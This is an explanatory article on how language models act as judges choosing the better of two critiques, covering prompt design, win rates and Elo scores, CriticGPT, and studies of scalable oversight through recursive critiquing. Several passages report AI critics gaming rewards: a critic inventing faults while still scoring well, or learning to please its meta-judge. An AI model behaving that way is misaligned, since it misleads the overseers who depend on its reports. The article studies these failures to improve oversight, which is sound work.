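# Asking a Language Model Which of Two Critiques Is Better, and How Reliable Its Choice Is

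## What the judge sees and what it is asked

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text and code faster than people can check it, so developers use other models to help check it. One model writes an answer, and a second writes a critique that points out flaws in the answer or confirms that it is right. Critiques also vary in quality, so a third model, or one of the first two, can choose the better of two critiques. Researchers use these choices to compare the models that write critiques and to train new ones.

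Here, an *answer* is the code or text being critiqued. The *critic* is the model or person that writes the critique, and the *judge* is the model or person that chooses between two items or scores one of them. A *pairwise verdict* is a judge's statement that one of two items is better, or that they tie. An *absolute score* is a number the judge gives to an item shown on its own.

### A function with a hole in it

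Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 participants a set of security-related programming tasks. One task was a Python function that takes a file path, returns the file, and refuses anything outside the directory /safedir. Few participants got it right: 12 percent of those with an AI assistant wrote a secure version, against 29 percent of those without. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, later had GPT-4 solve the same task and used the result to demonstrate CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI built on GPT-4. Without its error handling, and with shorter names, GPT-4's solution comes down to this:

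```python
def get_file(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise FileAccessError()
    return open(full, "r")
```

The function uses abspath() to turn the user's input into a full path from the root of the file system, then uses startswith() to check that this path begins with "/safedir". Because startswith() compares characters, not directories, the function also opens /safedir_backup/keys.txt, which it should refuse. A symbolic link (an entry in one directory that points to a file somewhere else) also passes the check, because abspath() does not follow links. The documentation for *os.path*, Python's module for handling file paths, lists realpath(), which does follow links, and recommends commonpath() over any character-by-character comparison.

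Programmers make this mistake in released software too. OSV's *CVE-2026-46338* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a Python library that was meant to read only from a directory such as docs but would also read from a neighbouring directory named docs_internal.

Now take two short critiques of the function, invented for the purpose.

> Critique 1: The startswith() check is unsafe. Paths like /safedir_backup/keys.txt and /safedir/../etc/passwd pass it, so the function opens files outside /safedir.

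> Critique 2: The function has no docstring. The "r" in open() is the default mode and can go.

Critique 1 first reports a real and serious bug, but the bug in its last sentence is hallucinated. The call to abspath() collapses the ".." before the check, so the path becomes /etc/passwd and the function refuses it. The claims in Critique 2 are all true but minor.

McAleese and colleagues pose this dilemma in general terms, and they had their human raters mark several features of each critique separately rather than give only an overall impression. A programmer who follows Critique 1 closes the hole and wastes a few minutes on a second one that does not exist, while one who follows Critique 2 adds a docstring and ships the code with the hole still in it. Critique 1 therefore seems better, at least if the reader can test the claims. The choice is less clear if the reader has to take every sentence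 on trust, or if the critique will serve as a model for future ones, since a critic trained on it may learn that it can invent a flaw without penalty when it also reports a real one.

The judge's choice also depends on what it knows. A judge has to understand startswith() to see what Critique 1 gets right, and abspath() to see what it gets wrong. A judge that understands neither could dismiss Critique 1 as alarmist and accept Critique 2 as a careful reading.

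Mixed critiques of this sort occur in practice. CriticGPT's real comments on the function included the path flaw and a warning that opening the file in read mode could create "unintended vulnerabilities". According to the paper's caption, the critic overstated the lesser issues.

### Four tasks that look alike

Researchers use the phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" for at least four different jobs. The choice between Critique 1 and Critique 2 is the job in the last row of this table.

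| Task | What the judge reads | What the judge returns |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring an answer | The question and one function | A number, say 6 out of 10 |
| Choosing between two answers | The question and two functions | The name of the better function |
| Writing a critique before choosing between two answers | The question and two functions | A written comparison, then the name of the better function |
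| Choosing between two critiques of one answer | The question, one function and two critiques of it | The name of the better critique |

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines the choice between answers as a mapping from an instruction *i* and two responses, *r*₁ and *r*₂, to one of the responses. For critiques, the input is an instruction *i*, a single response *r*, and two critiques of that response, *c*₁ and *c*₂, and the output is one of the critiques. A judge may think the response is very bad and still find the choice hard, because the response is only context for comparing the critiques.

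The word "critique" causes much of the confusion. Ke, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *CritiqueLLM*, use it for what a judge of answers writes, which is either a score or a win, tie or lose label, each with an explanation. One of the prompts in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) likewise has the judge justify its preference before naming answer "A" or "B". In these set-ups the critique is a step towards a verdict about answers, and the judge does not compare it with another critique.

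Some systems combine the tasks. *ReflectRM* (2026) has a model compare two responses in writing and then decide which of two such comparisons is better. These comparisons are critiques, but each discusses two answers instead of one. Code review is a closer match. For *SWR-Bench* (2025), three human experts looked at 1,000 pairs of reviews and chose the better review in each pair. Both reviews in a pair were about the same pull request (a proposed change to a shared code base). The model in that study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, instead assessed each review separately and compared the results to reach its preferences.

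A judge of critiques is also called a *meta-judge*. In *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) say that a judge evaluates a model's output, while a meta-judge evaluates an existing evaluation (a score, a rationale or a critique) of that output. By that definition, any model that chooses between Critique 1 and Critique 2 is a meta-judge.

### The parts of the prompt

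The prompt has to give the judge the question, the answer and the two critiques. It also has to state the criteria for choosing between them and the verdicts the judge may return. Two published prompts meet these requirements in different ways.

In *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a small critic at Meta and had GPT-4 compare its critiques with those of other models. In a few lines, they tell GPT-4 that both pieces of feedback concern the same response and ask which one can "point out key errors contained in the answer or provide constructive suggestions". GPT-4 then answers that the first is significantly better, that the second is significantly better, or that neither is. The printed template has places for the two critiques but none for the question and the answer, so GPT-4 could have checked the critiques only if it received those separately.

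The prompt in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) is longer and serves a neighbouring purpose. In that study a model scores a response out of five, with reasons, several times over, and the judge (the same model again) chooses between two of these scored explanations. The template has places for the question, the response and both judgments. It also reprints the rubric behind the original scores, which adds up points:

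- one if the response is relevant;
- another if it covers a substantial part of the question;
- a third if it answers the basic elements in a useful way;
- a fourth if it is direct, comprehensive and well organised;
- a fifth if it is impeccable.

The judge has to say which judgment "is more accurate according to the rubric", explain why, and only then name the winner.

Under Wang and colleagues' wording, Critique 1 should win because it names the key error. Their criterion does not penalise false claims. The "or" also helps Critique 2, because "add a docstring" is a constructive suggestion of a sort, and a lenient judge might answer "neither".

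The other prompt requires each critique to include a score. Suppose Critique 1 gives the function two points and Critique 2 gives it four. The rubric does not mention security, but two points suit a response that covers much of the request without resolving it, as a function that opens files but fails to confine them does. Critique 1 therefore probably wins under this prompt too, but this time because its score is more accurate. Its false sentence now counts against it, because the prompt lists accuracy in evaluating the response among the things to consider. If Critique 2 had also given two points, because of the docstring, the judge would have to weigh a sound score with trivial reasons against a sound score with one good reason and one false one, and the rubric gives no guidance on how to do that.

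"Better" thus means roughly "more useful" in the first prompt and "more faithful to the scoring rules" in the second, so it would be a mistake to pool verdicts from the two.

The list of permitted verdicts deserves as much attention as the criteria. The *Meta-Rewarding* template lets the judge name only one judgment or the other. More recent prompts vary widely:

- *ReflectRM* permits no tie between two critiques.
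- *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which compares peer reviews of scientific papers, accepts only a 0 or a 1.
- *EnGRICH* (2026) reproduces a prompt for comparing answers in which the judge says whether the winner is slightly or significantly better.
- *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), where the items are chains of reasoning, splits the tie into "both equally good" and "both equally bad".

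Suppose the judge compares Critique 2 with a third critique that complains only about the length of the variable names. If the judge has only two options, it must still pick a winner, and its choice is recorded as a preference whatever the reason for it. The three options used by Wang and colleagues also allow a tie. A fourth option allows the judge to record that neither critique is good, which is useful to anyone who wants to train a critic on the winners.

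Some prompts give the judge a reference to compare the critiques against. *InternReviewner & InternAdvocate* shows the judge a human-written review and tells it to treat similarity to that review as a sign of quality. For the /safedir function, the reference could be a security expert's note on startswith(), so the judge would no longer have to find the flaw on its own. The drawback is that a critique gets no credit for finding a real flaw that the human missed.

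### From single verdicts to win rates and Elo scores

A single verdict is weak evidence of how good a critic is, so researchers collect many and summarise them. Suppose critics A and B each criticise the same 100 answers, and a judge prefers A's critique 58 times, prefers B's 30 times, and calls 12 ties. If each tie counts as half a win and half a loss, as McAleese and colleagues count them, A's *win rate* is (58 + 6)/100, or 64 percent.

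A win rate always depends on the opponent. With GPT-4 as the judge of critiques, Shepherd's average win rate was 87 percent against one rival and 53 percent against another. To put several critics on one scale, researchers borrow the *Elo score* from chess. Each critic gets a rating *R*, and the ratings predict how often a judge will prefer one critic's work to another's:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

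If A's rating is 100 points above B's, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1/(1 + 0.56) is about 0.64, which is the 64 percent in the example. Adding 500 points to every critic's rating changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between ratings.

In practice, a fitting procedure starts from the verdicts and searches for the ratings that best reproduce them. The ratings can then be used to predict results for pairs that were never compared. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C about 76 percent of the time. This assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale. If a judge tends to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of ratings can reproduce its verdicts.

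Elo scores do not require pairwise questions either. In the study by McAleese and colleagues, human judges saw four critiques of the same code at once and rated each from 1 to 7, and the researchers derived pairwise preferences from those ratings. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* assigns Elo scores to individual judgments of one response, not to critics. Its formula uses powers of *e*, which gives the same curve in different units.

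The verdicts can be used to train critics as well as rank them. A *preference pair* consists of two items, one marked as preferred. A method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses these pairs to make a model more likely to write the preferred item and less likely to write the other. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) includes a simple version of this as a baseline, in which Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct labels which of two critiques is better and DPO trains a critic on the labels. If the judge prefers Critique 1 to Critique 2, the new critic learns from all of Critique 1, including its false last sentence. McAleese and colleagues used human ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a critique, and then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

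## Why judge the critiques and not just the answer

Developers could train a critic without comparing critiques, by having it grade each answer as well as criticise it and rewarding it whenever its grade matches the one experts gave. There are three arguments for judging the critiques themselves. A correct grade does not show that the critique found the real flaw. A judge who could not have found the flaw alone may still recognise it once a critique points it out, and a second critique can show the judge what the first one missed. There is good evidence that a correct grade can come with a bad critique, mixed evidence that critiques are easier to judge than answers, and little direct evidence that a second critique helps.

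### Right grades for wrong reasons

Suppose a critic calls the /safedir function insecure because open() in read mode might overwrite a file. The grade is right, but the reason is nonsense. If the reward depends only on the grade, this critique gets the same reward as one that identifies the real flaw, the use of startswith().

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into this problem with a critic for mathematical proofs. The critic listed a proof's faults and then scored the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. If the critic's score was *s*′ and the expert's was *s*, the reward (given the right format) was

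R = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

A critic rewarded for its score but not for the faults it lists could give a flawed proof the right score, invent every fault and still receive the full reward. To prevent this, the researchers had mathematicians score critiques, trained a meta-judge on those scores, and multiplied the critic's reward by the meta-judge's score for its critique. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while the accuracy of the critic's scores stayed the same, so checking only the scores would have missed the improvement. However, the quality figures came from the same meta-judge that supplied part of the reward, so the critic may partly have learned to write critiques that this meta-judge rates highly. The meta-judge also scored critiques one at a time, so the result supports judging critiques but is not evidence about comparing them.

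Other researchers have since adopted similar rewards. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies one to critics of images. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) gives a critic of proofs 1.0 if its complaint matches the known error exactly, 0.75 for a basic match and 0.5 for a poor one, so a critic that reaches the right verdict but names the wrong flaw still gets half marks. A critic that is wrong about whether the proof holds gets 0.

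Judges of answers have the same weakness, and it seems to have harmed a model trained with one of them. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that choose between answers and explain their choice. On a set of human preferences called HelpSteer3, RRM-32B chose correctly 74.7 percent of the time and Qwen3-14B 74.1 percent. Among those correct choices, RRM-32B's explanation missed the reference reasons in 59 percent of cases, against 40 percent for Qwen3-14B. The researchers then used each judge to train the same small model. Its performance kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge but collapsed with RRM-32B. The comparison covers only two judges, which differ in other ways too, so bad reasons may not be the whole cause, but nobody could have predicted the collapse from the accuracy figures.

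Training a model only on verdicts can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its share of correct choices with bad reasons rose from 40.0 to 46.9 percent; when they also rewarded the reasons, it fell to 29.2 percent. An 8-billion-parameter model barely changed under verdict-only training. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) gives an example involving two descriptions of a video-game character. The model trained only on verdicts wrote generic remarks and found none of the three problems human annotators had named, while the model also trained on reasons found all three.

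Better models may make this problem smaller. In the HelpSteer3 test, the share of correct choices with bad reasons was 44.8 percent for the small Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 11.7 percent for GPT-5-thinking and 5.6 percent for Gemini-3-Pro. The test favored Gemini-3-Pro, because it also wrote the reference reasons and decided whether explanations matched them. GPT-5-thinking had no such advantage, and it still gave bad reasons for about one in nine of its correct choices.

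A more practical difficulty is knowing what a good critique would say. *EnGRICH* uses a model to turn human feedback into a checklist of reasons. If a critique makes *a* claims, the checklist has *h* items and *M* of them match, the critique scores 2*M*/(*a* + *h*). For example, a critique with four claims, two of which match items on a five-item checklist, would score 4/9. Many data sets have no such feedback. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trains a model to criticise each step of its own reasoning, but because no correct step-by-step critiques exist to learn from, it rewards the critic only for being right about the final answer. One way to avoid this problem is to ask a judge which of two critiques is better, provided the judge can tell a good critique from a bad one without a checklist.

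### Can a judge check what it could not find?

Much of this work goes back to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022). They trained models at OpenAI to criticise summaries, and they state their assumption that a model's help must be easier to evaluate than the original task. Their example is that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. Most programmers would need some time to notice the hole in the /safedir function, but once somebody mentions /safedir_backup, they can check it in a minute.

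They also make the argument in terms borrowed from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. An answer is good if no valid critique of it exists:

there is an answer such that, for every critique, the critique fails

Nobody can read every possible critique, but a capable model can search for the most damaging one, and a person then has to check only that. If the critique is too hard to check, another model can criticise it, which adds one more "there is" or "for every" to the statement. In principle, the chain can continue until it reaches something a person can settle. The analogy assumes that the person checks the last item reliably, and experiments have to test whether people can.

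The experiments by Saunders and colleagues are only partly encouraging. Some people wrote summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Other people found the flaw 27 percent of the time when working alone and 45 percent of the time when they could read up to eight critiques from a model, so the critiques helped them recognise flaws they would have missed. Yet when people ranked critiques, they agreed with one another about 75 percent of the time, no more often than when they ranked summaries. We would expect more agreement if critiques were much easier to judge. However, summaries are already fairly easy to judge, so this result may not carry over to harder tasks. McAleese and colleagues found that raters of code critiques agreed more once they had a description of a known bug.

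Shao and colleagues report better results with models. They think reviewing the faults a critic has reported is easier than finding faults from scratch, and that models learn to do it from fewer examples. The labelling system they built on this idea generates several critiques of each proof, then several meta-judgments of each critique that reports a fault. It counts a fault only if most of the meta-judgments confirm it. In the last two rounds of training, the system replaced human labellers, and its labels agreed well with those of experts.

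### Detecting a flaw and pointing it out

A judge of critiques can reward only what some critic has put into words. Saunders and colleagues therefore asked whether models notice flaws that they fail to point out. They compared three abilities, each measured by the quality of the answers it yields:

- **Generating:** take one answer from the model as it comes.
- **Discriminating:** take two answers and keep the one that the model itself rates as less likely to be flawed.
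- **Critiquing:** take two answers, have the model criticise each, and keep the one whose critique a human finds less serious.

If discriminating gives better answers than critiquing, the model can detect flaws that it does not explain. This was the case for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, and the gap for summaries stayed about the same as models grew. For addition and reading-comprehension questions, critiquing gave better answers. One likely reason is that the critiquing measure relies on someone who knows the truth to discard false critiques.

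Later evidence from code also suggests the opposite. McAleese and colleagues trained a model to predict whether someone had planted a bug in a program. In the 10 percent of cases where this model was most confidently wrong, their critics still caught the planted bug about 54 percent of the time. Writing a critique can evidently bring out knowledge that a yes-or-no prediction does not. So the gap depends on the task and how one measures it. Where it is large, comparing critiques will not help much, because neither one describes the flaw.

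### Wen and colleagues' test

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested the idea most directly in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They propose that criticising a critique is easier than criticising an answer, and that criticising a critique of a critique is easier still.

In one study, 32 people with bachelor's degrees, 22 of them from scientific and technical subjects, answered multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. At the lowest level, a participant answered a question and explained why. At the second, a participant read two such answers, criticised them and then answered the question. At the third, a participant read the two answers and two critiques of them before answering. Each person had up to 20 minutes per question. Nobody had to say which critique was better, so the accuracy figures measure how often people answered the exam question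 correctly after reading critiques.

| Task (64 questions each) | Answering alone | After reading two answers | After also reading two critiques | Majority vote of critics, equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (CET-6) | 49.1% (18.4 min) | 58.1% (17.0 min) | 60.9% (15.8 min) | 60.8% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% (14.6 min) | 82.5% (14.6 min) | 90.6% (15.5 min) | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% (17.8 min) | 78.7% (13.9 min) | 84.4% (10.3 min) | 84.4% |
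| Figure puzzles | 65.0% (16.7 min) | 75.0% (16.0 min) | 79.7% (15.0 min) | 77.1% |
| Civil service test | 69.7% (16.3 min) | 84.4% (15.5 min) | 85.9% (12.6 min) | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at every level in every task, and the time per person fell in every task except mathematics. Participants became more confident. But the last reader benefited from the work of four other people. For an English question, the two answers, two critiques and final reading took about 87 minutes in total.

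The last column of the table shows accuracy when the same total effort goes into more critiques at the level below, with a majority vote to settle the answer. Reading the critiques raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 points over a single critic, but by only 1.6 points over the vote, which is one question in 64. The advantage over the vote disappeared in Chinese reading. A score of 80 percent on 64 questions has a standard error of about five points, so most of these differences could be chance. Extra effort may therefore explain about two thirds of the gain from judging critiques, and possibly all of it.

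The gain could also come from following the majority, since a reader who sees that three of four earlier participants chose B can choose B without thinking. Wen and colleagues tested this with a "naive vote", which takes the most common of all the earlier answers. It did worse than the readers in every task, by 3 to 9 points. But the naive vote is a weak baseline, because it gives the first answers as much weight as the more accurate critiques. A reader who copied one of the two critics at random would on average score as well as a single critic, which beats the naive vote in all five tasks. The actual readers beat random copying by 1.6 to 8.1 points, so they probably did more than count answers, most clearly in mathematics.

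The researchers added another level for English and mathematics, in which participants also read two critiques of critiques. Accuracy rose again, to 67.2 percent in English and 93.8 percent in mathematics, compared with 63.3 and 91.2 percent for the best vote of equal effort. These results are the most favourable to the claim that the pattern repeats, but the margin over the vote is about two questions in each set.

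In the next experiment, the same people judged the work of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, on harder mathematics and English questions that the models answered better than the people did. The models wrote everything up to the last level, and a human gave the final answer.

| Questions and model | Human alone | Human reads model's answers | Human also reads its critiques | Human also reads its critiques of critiques |
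|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Critiques helped in three of the four rows, but the extra level then lowered accuracy in the same three. With the larger model on English, people who read its critiques scored 64.1 percent, while the critiques led to the right answer 65.6 percent of the time, so these readers would have done better to accept what the model wrote. Time did not fall steadily either, since mathematics questions took people 23.2 minutes alone and 23.9 with the smaller model's critiques.

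When models filled every role, the pattern mostly did not hold. Across several models and five question sets, critiques and critiques of critiques rarely improved on the first answers. On questions that the models usually got wrong, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy in mathematics rose slowly, from 31.7 percent to 34.6, 35.2 and then 35.9. On difficult science questions, Gemma2-9B rose from 19.7 to 24.4 percent with critiques, then slipped to 22.6 with critiques of critiques. The most informative cases for a judge of critiques are those where one of the two items from the level below was right and the other wrong. In these cases, Qwen2.5-14B reached the right answer 52 to 56 percent of the time and Gemma2-9B 42 to 51 percent, compared with 50 percent for choosing between the items at random. Both are small models from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to the judges of 2026.

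### What a rival critique can show

A judge who sees only one critique can check what it claims but may not notice what it leaves out. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes how a Nemotron model was trained in olympiad mathematics, includes a prompt for checking a single critique of a proof. The prompt instructs the meta-judge to disregard every part of the proof that the critique accepted as correct. A critique that overlooks a fatal gap can therefore pass as long as the faults it reports are real and the score it gives the proof fits those faults. Critique 2 of the /safedir function, which makes true remarks about the docstring and the default mode, might do well under such a rule. The omission is obvious to a judge who also sees Critique 1 and understands startswith().

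The closest experimental support comes from a study in which people read arguments for competing answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 participants difficult two-choice questions and let them talk to a version of GPT-4 that got 75 percent of the questions right. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which made them more accurate where the model was wrong, but not overall. By analogy, a rival critique may help most when the first one is wrong and may cause some needless doubt when the first is right.

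Judging the critiques doesn't help if both miss the same flaw. If each critic misses a flaw 40 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both miss it 16 percent of the time. If they always err together, both miss it 40 percent of the time, and the second critic catches nothing that the first missed.

Wen and colleagues found that models rarely recover from shared errors. When both first answers were wrong, Qwen2.5-14B found the right one 1.1 percent of the time as a critic, and Gemma2-9B 13.6 percent. When both items at the next level were wrong, the figures were 1.6 and 4.8 percent. Using different models may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that, on 92 errors one automated judge made on a medical benchmark, three language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8 percent of the time, about twice the 27.5 percent expected if their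 errors were independent. Those models were judging answers, but critics learn from much the same text and may well share blind spots too. Silva and colleagues list shared model biases among the unsolved problems of meta-judging.

### When a false critique persuades

A judge shown both critiques can also choose the wrong one. Saunders and colleagues concede that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one. For example, the false sentence in Critique 1 looks credible because the ".." trick does work against many other programs.

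People are open to this kind of persuasion. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues had participants research a model's answers online, and the participants grew more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong. They also describe a 2024 experiment by Khan and others in which an adviser argued for one side and was wrong half of the time. Judges were less accurate when the adviser was more capable. McAleese and colleagues, summarizing the same work, report that when two advisers argued against each other, judges were more accurate when the advisers were more persuasive. That contrast is perhaps the best argument for showing a judge two critiques, although it comes from debates about short stories that the judges had not read.

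A single critique can strongly influence expert readers as well. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who had read the same detailed AI critique of a scientific paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original conference ratings had been 3, 6, 6 and 8. The AI critique may have drawn the readers towards one view, but one paper is too small a sample to tell.

Attempts to judge answers using critiques have failed in some settings. Saunders and colleagues had a model critique honest and misleading summaries, then tried to tell the two kinds apart by how helpful the model rated its best critique of each summary. This never worked as well as asking the model directly whether the summary was flawed. They suspect that their measure of helpfulness favoured nitpicks. McAleese and colleagues showed programmers two solutions to a hard competition problem, each with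 a critique. Only one solution passed the tests, and the critiques did not significantly help the programmers pick it. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find such difficult pairs but used little computing power on the critiques, and the critics could not find the bugs.

More recent models do better under certain conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) had weaker models judge whether a stronger model's answers were correct on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. In one condition the stronger model defended its own answer, and in the other a critic could also agree or disagree with it. The paper scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight.

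The critic raised this score by 14.0 points when Qwen3.5-35B judged Qwen3.5-122B, by 14.0 when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by 15.7 when Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In those pairings, the judge also checked much less for itself once the critic had spoken, and it treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself.

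With only five pairings, this is still a hypothesis, and the judges were labelling answers, not choosing between critiques. But it suggests two checks a developer can run before relying on such a judge: whether the critic finds flaws the judge would miss, and whether the judge tests the critic's claims against the code.

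## What makes one critique better than another

A critique can report flaws that aren't in the answer or miss some that are. *Precision* is the share of a critique's claims that are true. *Recall* is the share of the answer's important flaws that the critique reports.

Critique 1 of the /safedir function claims that the startswith() check is unsafe, that /safedir_backup/keys.txt passes it, and that /safedir/../etc/passwd passes it. Two of these three claims are true, so its precision is 2/3. The function has two important flaws, the character-by-character comparison and the symbolic links. Critique 1 reports one of them, so its recall is 1/2. Critique 2 has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.

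Catching real flaws and avoiding false claims conflict because a critic can always say more. A critic that lists every suspicion will catch more real flaws than one that mentions only what it is sure of, but it will also report more false ones. At the extremes, an empty critique makes no false claims, and a critique that calls every line unsafe misses nothing. A judge therefore has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each additional real flaw caught, and that depends on who will have to deal with the false alarms.

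### How people judged CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues studied in detail how people choose the better of two critiques of code. The judges in their main comparisons were human contractors from the pool that also labelled training data for ChatGPT, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python.

The researchers wanted programs with known flaws, so they paid contractors to add some. Each contractor edited a subtle bug into a program that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had caught it in code review. Contractors were supposed to check that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. They also used a second set of programs, in which ChatGPT had made the mistakes itself and a contractor had already spotted them. The inserted bugs were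 more severe on average and harder for people to catch, but the natural ones better reflect the errors models make.

For each program, a rater saw four critiques side by side, without knowing who or what had written them, together with the description of the known bug. The rater then scored every critique from 1 to 7 on these points:

- whether it pointed out the known bug;
- whether it missed any clear and severe problem;
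- whether it contained a nitpick;
- whether it contained a fake problem, which the paper elsewhere calls a hallucinated bug;
- how concise it was;
- how good it was overall, compared with the other three.

The questions about known and missed bugs measure something like recall, and the question about fake problems measures something like precision. Neither covers nitpicks, which are true but not worth the reader's time. For the overall score, raters had instructions to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks.

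The four critiques appeared together because people rate more consistently within one comparison than across separate ones. On the naturally occurring bugs, the overall scores produced these preferences:

| Comparison | How often raters preferred the first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| A person helped by CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
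| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

A preference rate of 62.8 percent corresponds to a lead of about 91 Elo points. The intervals are narrow partly because they are only 69 percent intervals, which extend about one standard error on each side. A 95 percent interval for the first row would run from roughly 58 to 67 percent, still above half. On the inserted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time.

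The human reviewers spent a median of about fifty minutes on each critique and could run the code and consult manuals. After reading their work, the researchers found three main reasons why raters preferred the models' critiques. In order of importance, the humans made fewer comments, they sometimes did not know the library, and some of the bugs were hard. The researchers also note that these contractors were typical of the people who label such data and that better human reviewers surely exist. Because the researchers ranked the smaller number of comments first, the raters probably preferred the models largely for their coverage.

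### More bugs caught, more bugs invented

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug. Models that hallucinated more bugs also caught more real ones. Training with human preferences made CriticGPT more cautious. Without any further search, its claims were more often right, but it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on naturally occurring bugs.

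To adjust this balance without training the critic again, the researchers added a search step. CriticGPT writes a critique as a series of comments, each attached to a quotation from the code. The search makes the model begin a quotation, samples four ways of continuing, and keeps the two that the reward model (which predicts human ratings) scores highest. It then makes the model begin another quotation after each of those two, and so on for four rounds. This gives 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 candidate critiques, and the search picks the one with the highest value of

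reward-model score + λ × number of quotations

Each comment in a critique adds λ to its score. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 before this addition and one with four comments scores 0.7. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 1.1, so the short critique ranks higher. If λ is 0.2, they are 1.4 and 1.5, so the long one does. When the researchers varied λ, they found that more comprehensive critiques also contained more spurious claims.

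People who worked with CriticGPT did better than any point on this curve. They edited the model's critique, deleting comments more often than they added them. The edited critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. This fits the argument that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one.

Yet the raters did not clearly prefer the edited critiques, even though they were more precise. The edited critiques beat those of a person working alone in 60.4 percent of comparisons, and CriticGPT's unedited ones did so in 62.8 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. This comparison is indirect because both figures are measured against a third party, but it suggests that an overall preference may not reflect a modest gain in precision. A developer who cares about hallucinated bugs should ask about them separately, as the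 researchers did.

They do not know which balance is best for training. Finding out would cost too much, because they would have to collect a full set of human ratings with critiques from each point on the curve, train a model on each set, and compare the models.

Another of their experiments shows why the right balance depends on the use. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, they agreed that it had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person re-rated supposedly flawless answers without a critique, only 6 percent received a similarly poor rating. The higher figure reflects both CriticGPT's selection of suspicious answers and its explanations of what was wrong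 with them. Still, about three quarters of its reports led to no substantial change. Someone cleaning a large data set might accept that rate, but a programmer who has to read every comment might stop reading them.

### Raters agree more when they know of a bug

The raters in this study often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. McAleese and colleagues measured agreement by counting how often two raters who had rated the same pair of critiques preferred the same one. Agreement was low for poorly rated programs from ordinary ChatGPT data. It was significantly higher for programs with an inserted bug, where the raters had a description of what was wrong. Raters agreed most on whether a critique mentioned the known bug, and less on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks.

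A known bug gives raters something specific to look for. Without one, they must work out what is wrong with the program, and two raters who notice different problems will value different critiques. Raters may also be unable to check an obscure claim, or may miss a serious flaw that both critiques leave out.

Two details of the method make the exact size of the effect uncertain. The researchers broke ties at random, so two raters who both thought the critiques equally good would count as disagreeing half the time. Low agreement may therefore reflect ties as well as real disagreement. The two groups of programs also differed in more than whether raters had a description of the bug. The inserted bugs were chosen to be subtle and tended to be severe, and a severe bug might make the better critique easier to identify even without a description.

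Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test in *CRITICEVAL*. They asked several models to score critiques one at a time, both with and without a reference critique that human experts had checked and corrected. They then measured how closely the models' scores followed those of human experts, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judge | With a reference critique | Without one |
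|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Claude-instant-1 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
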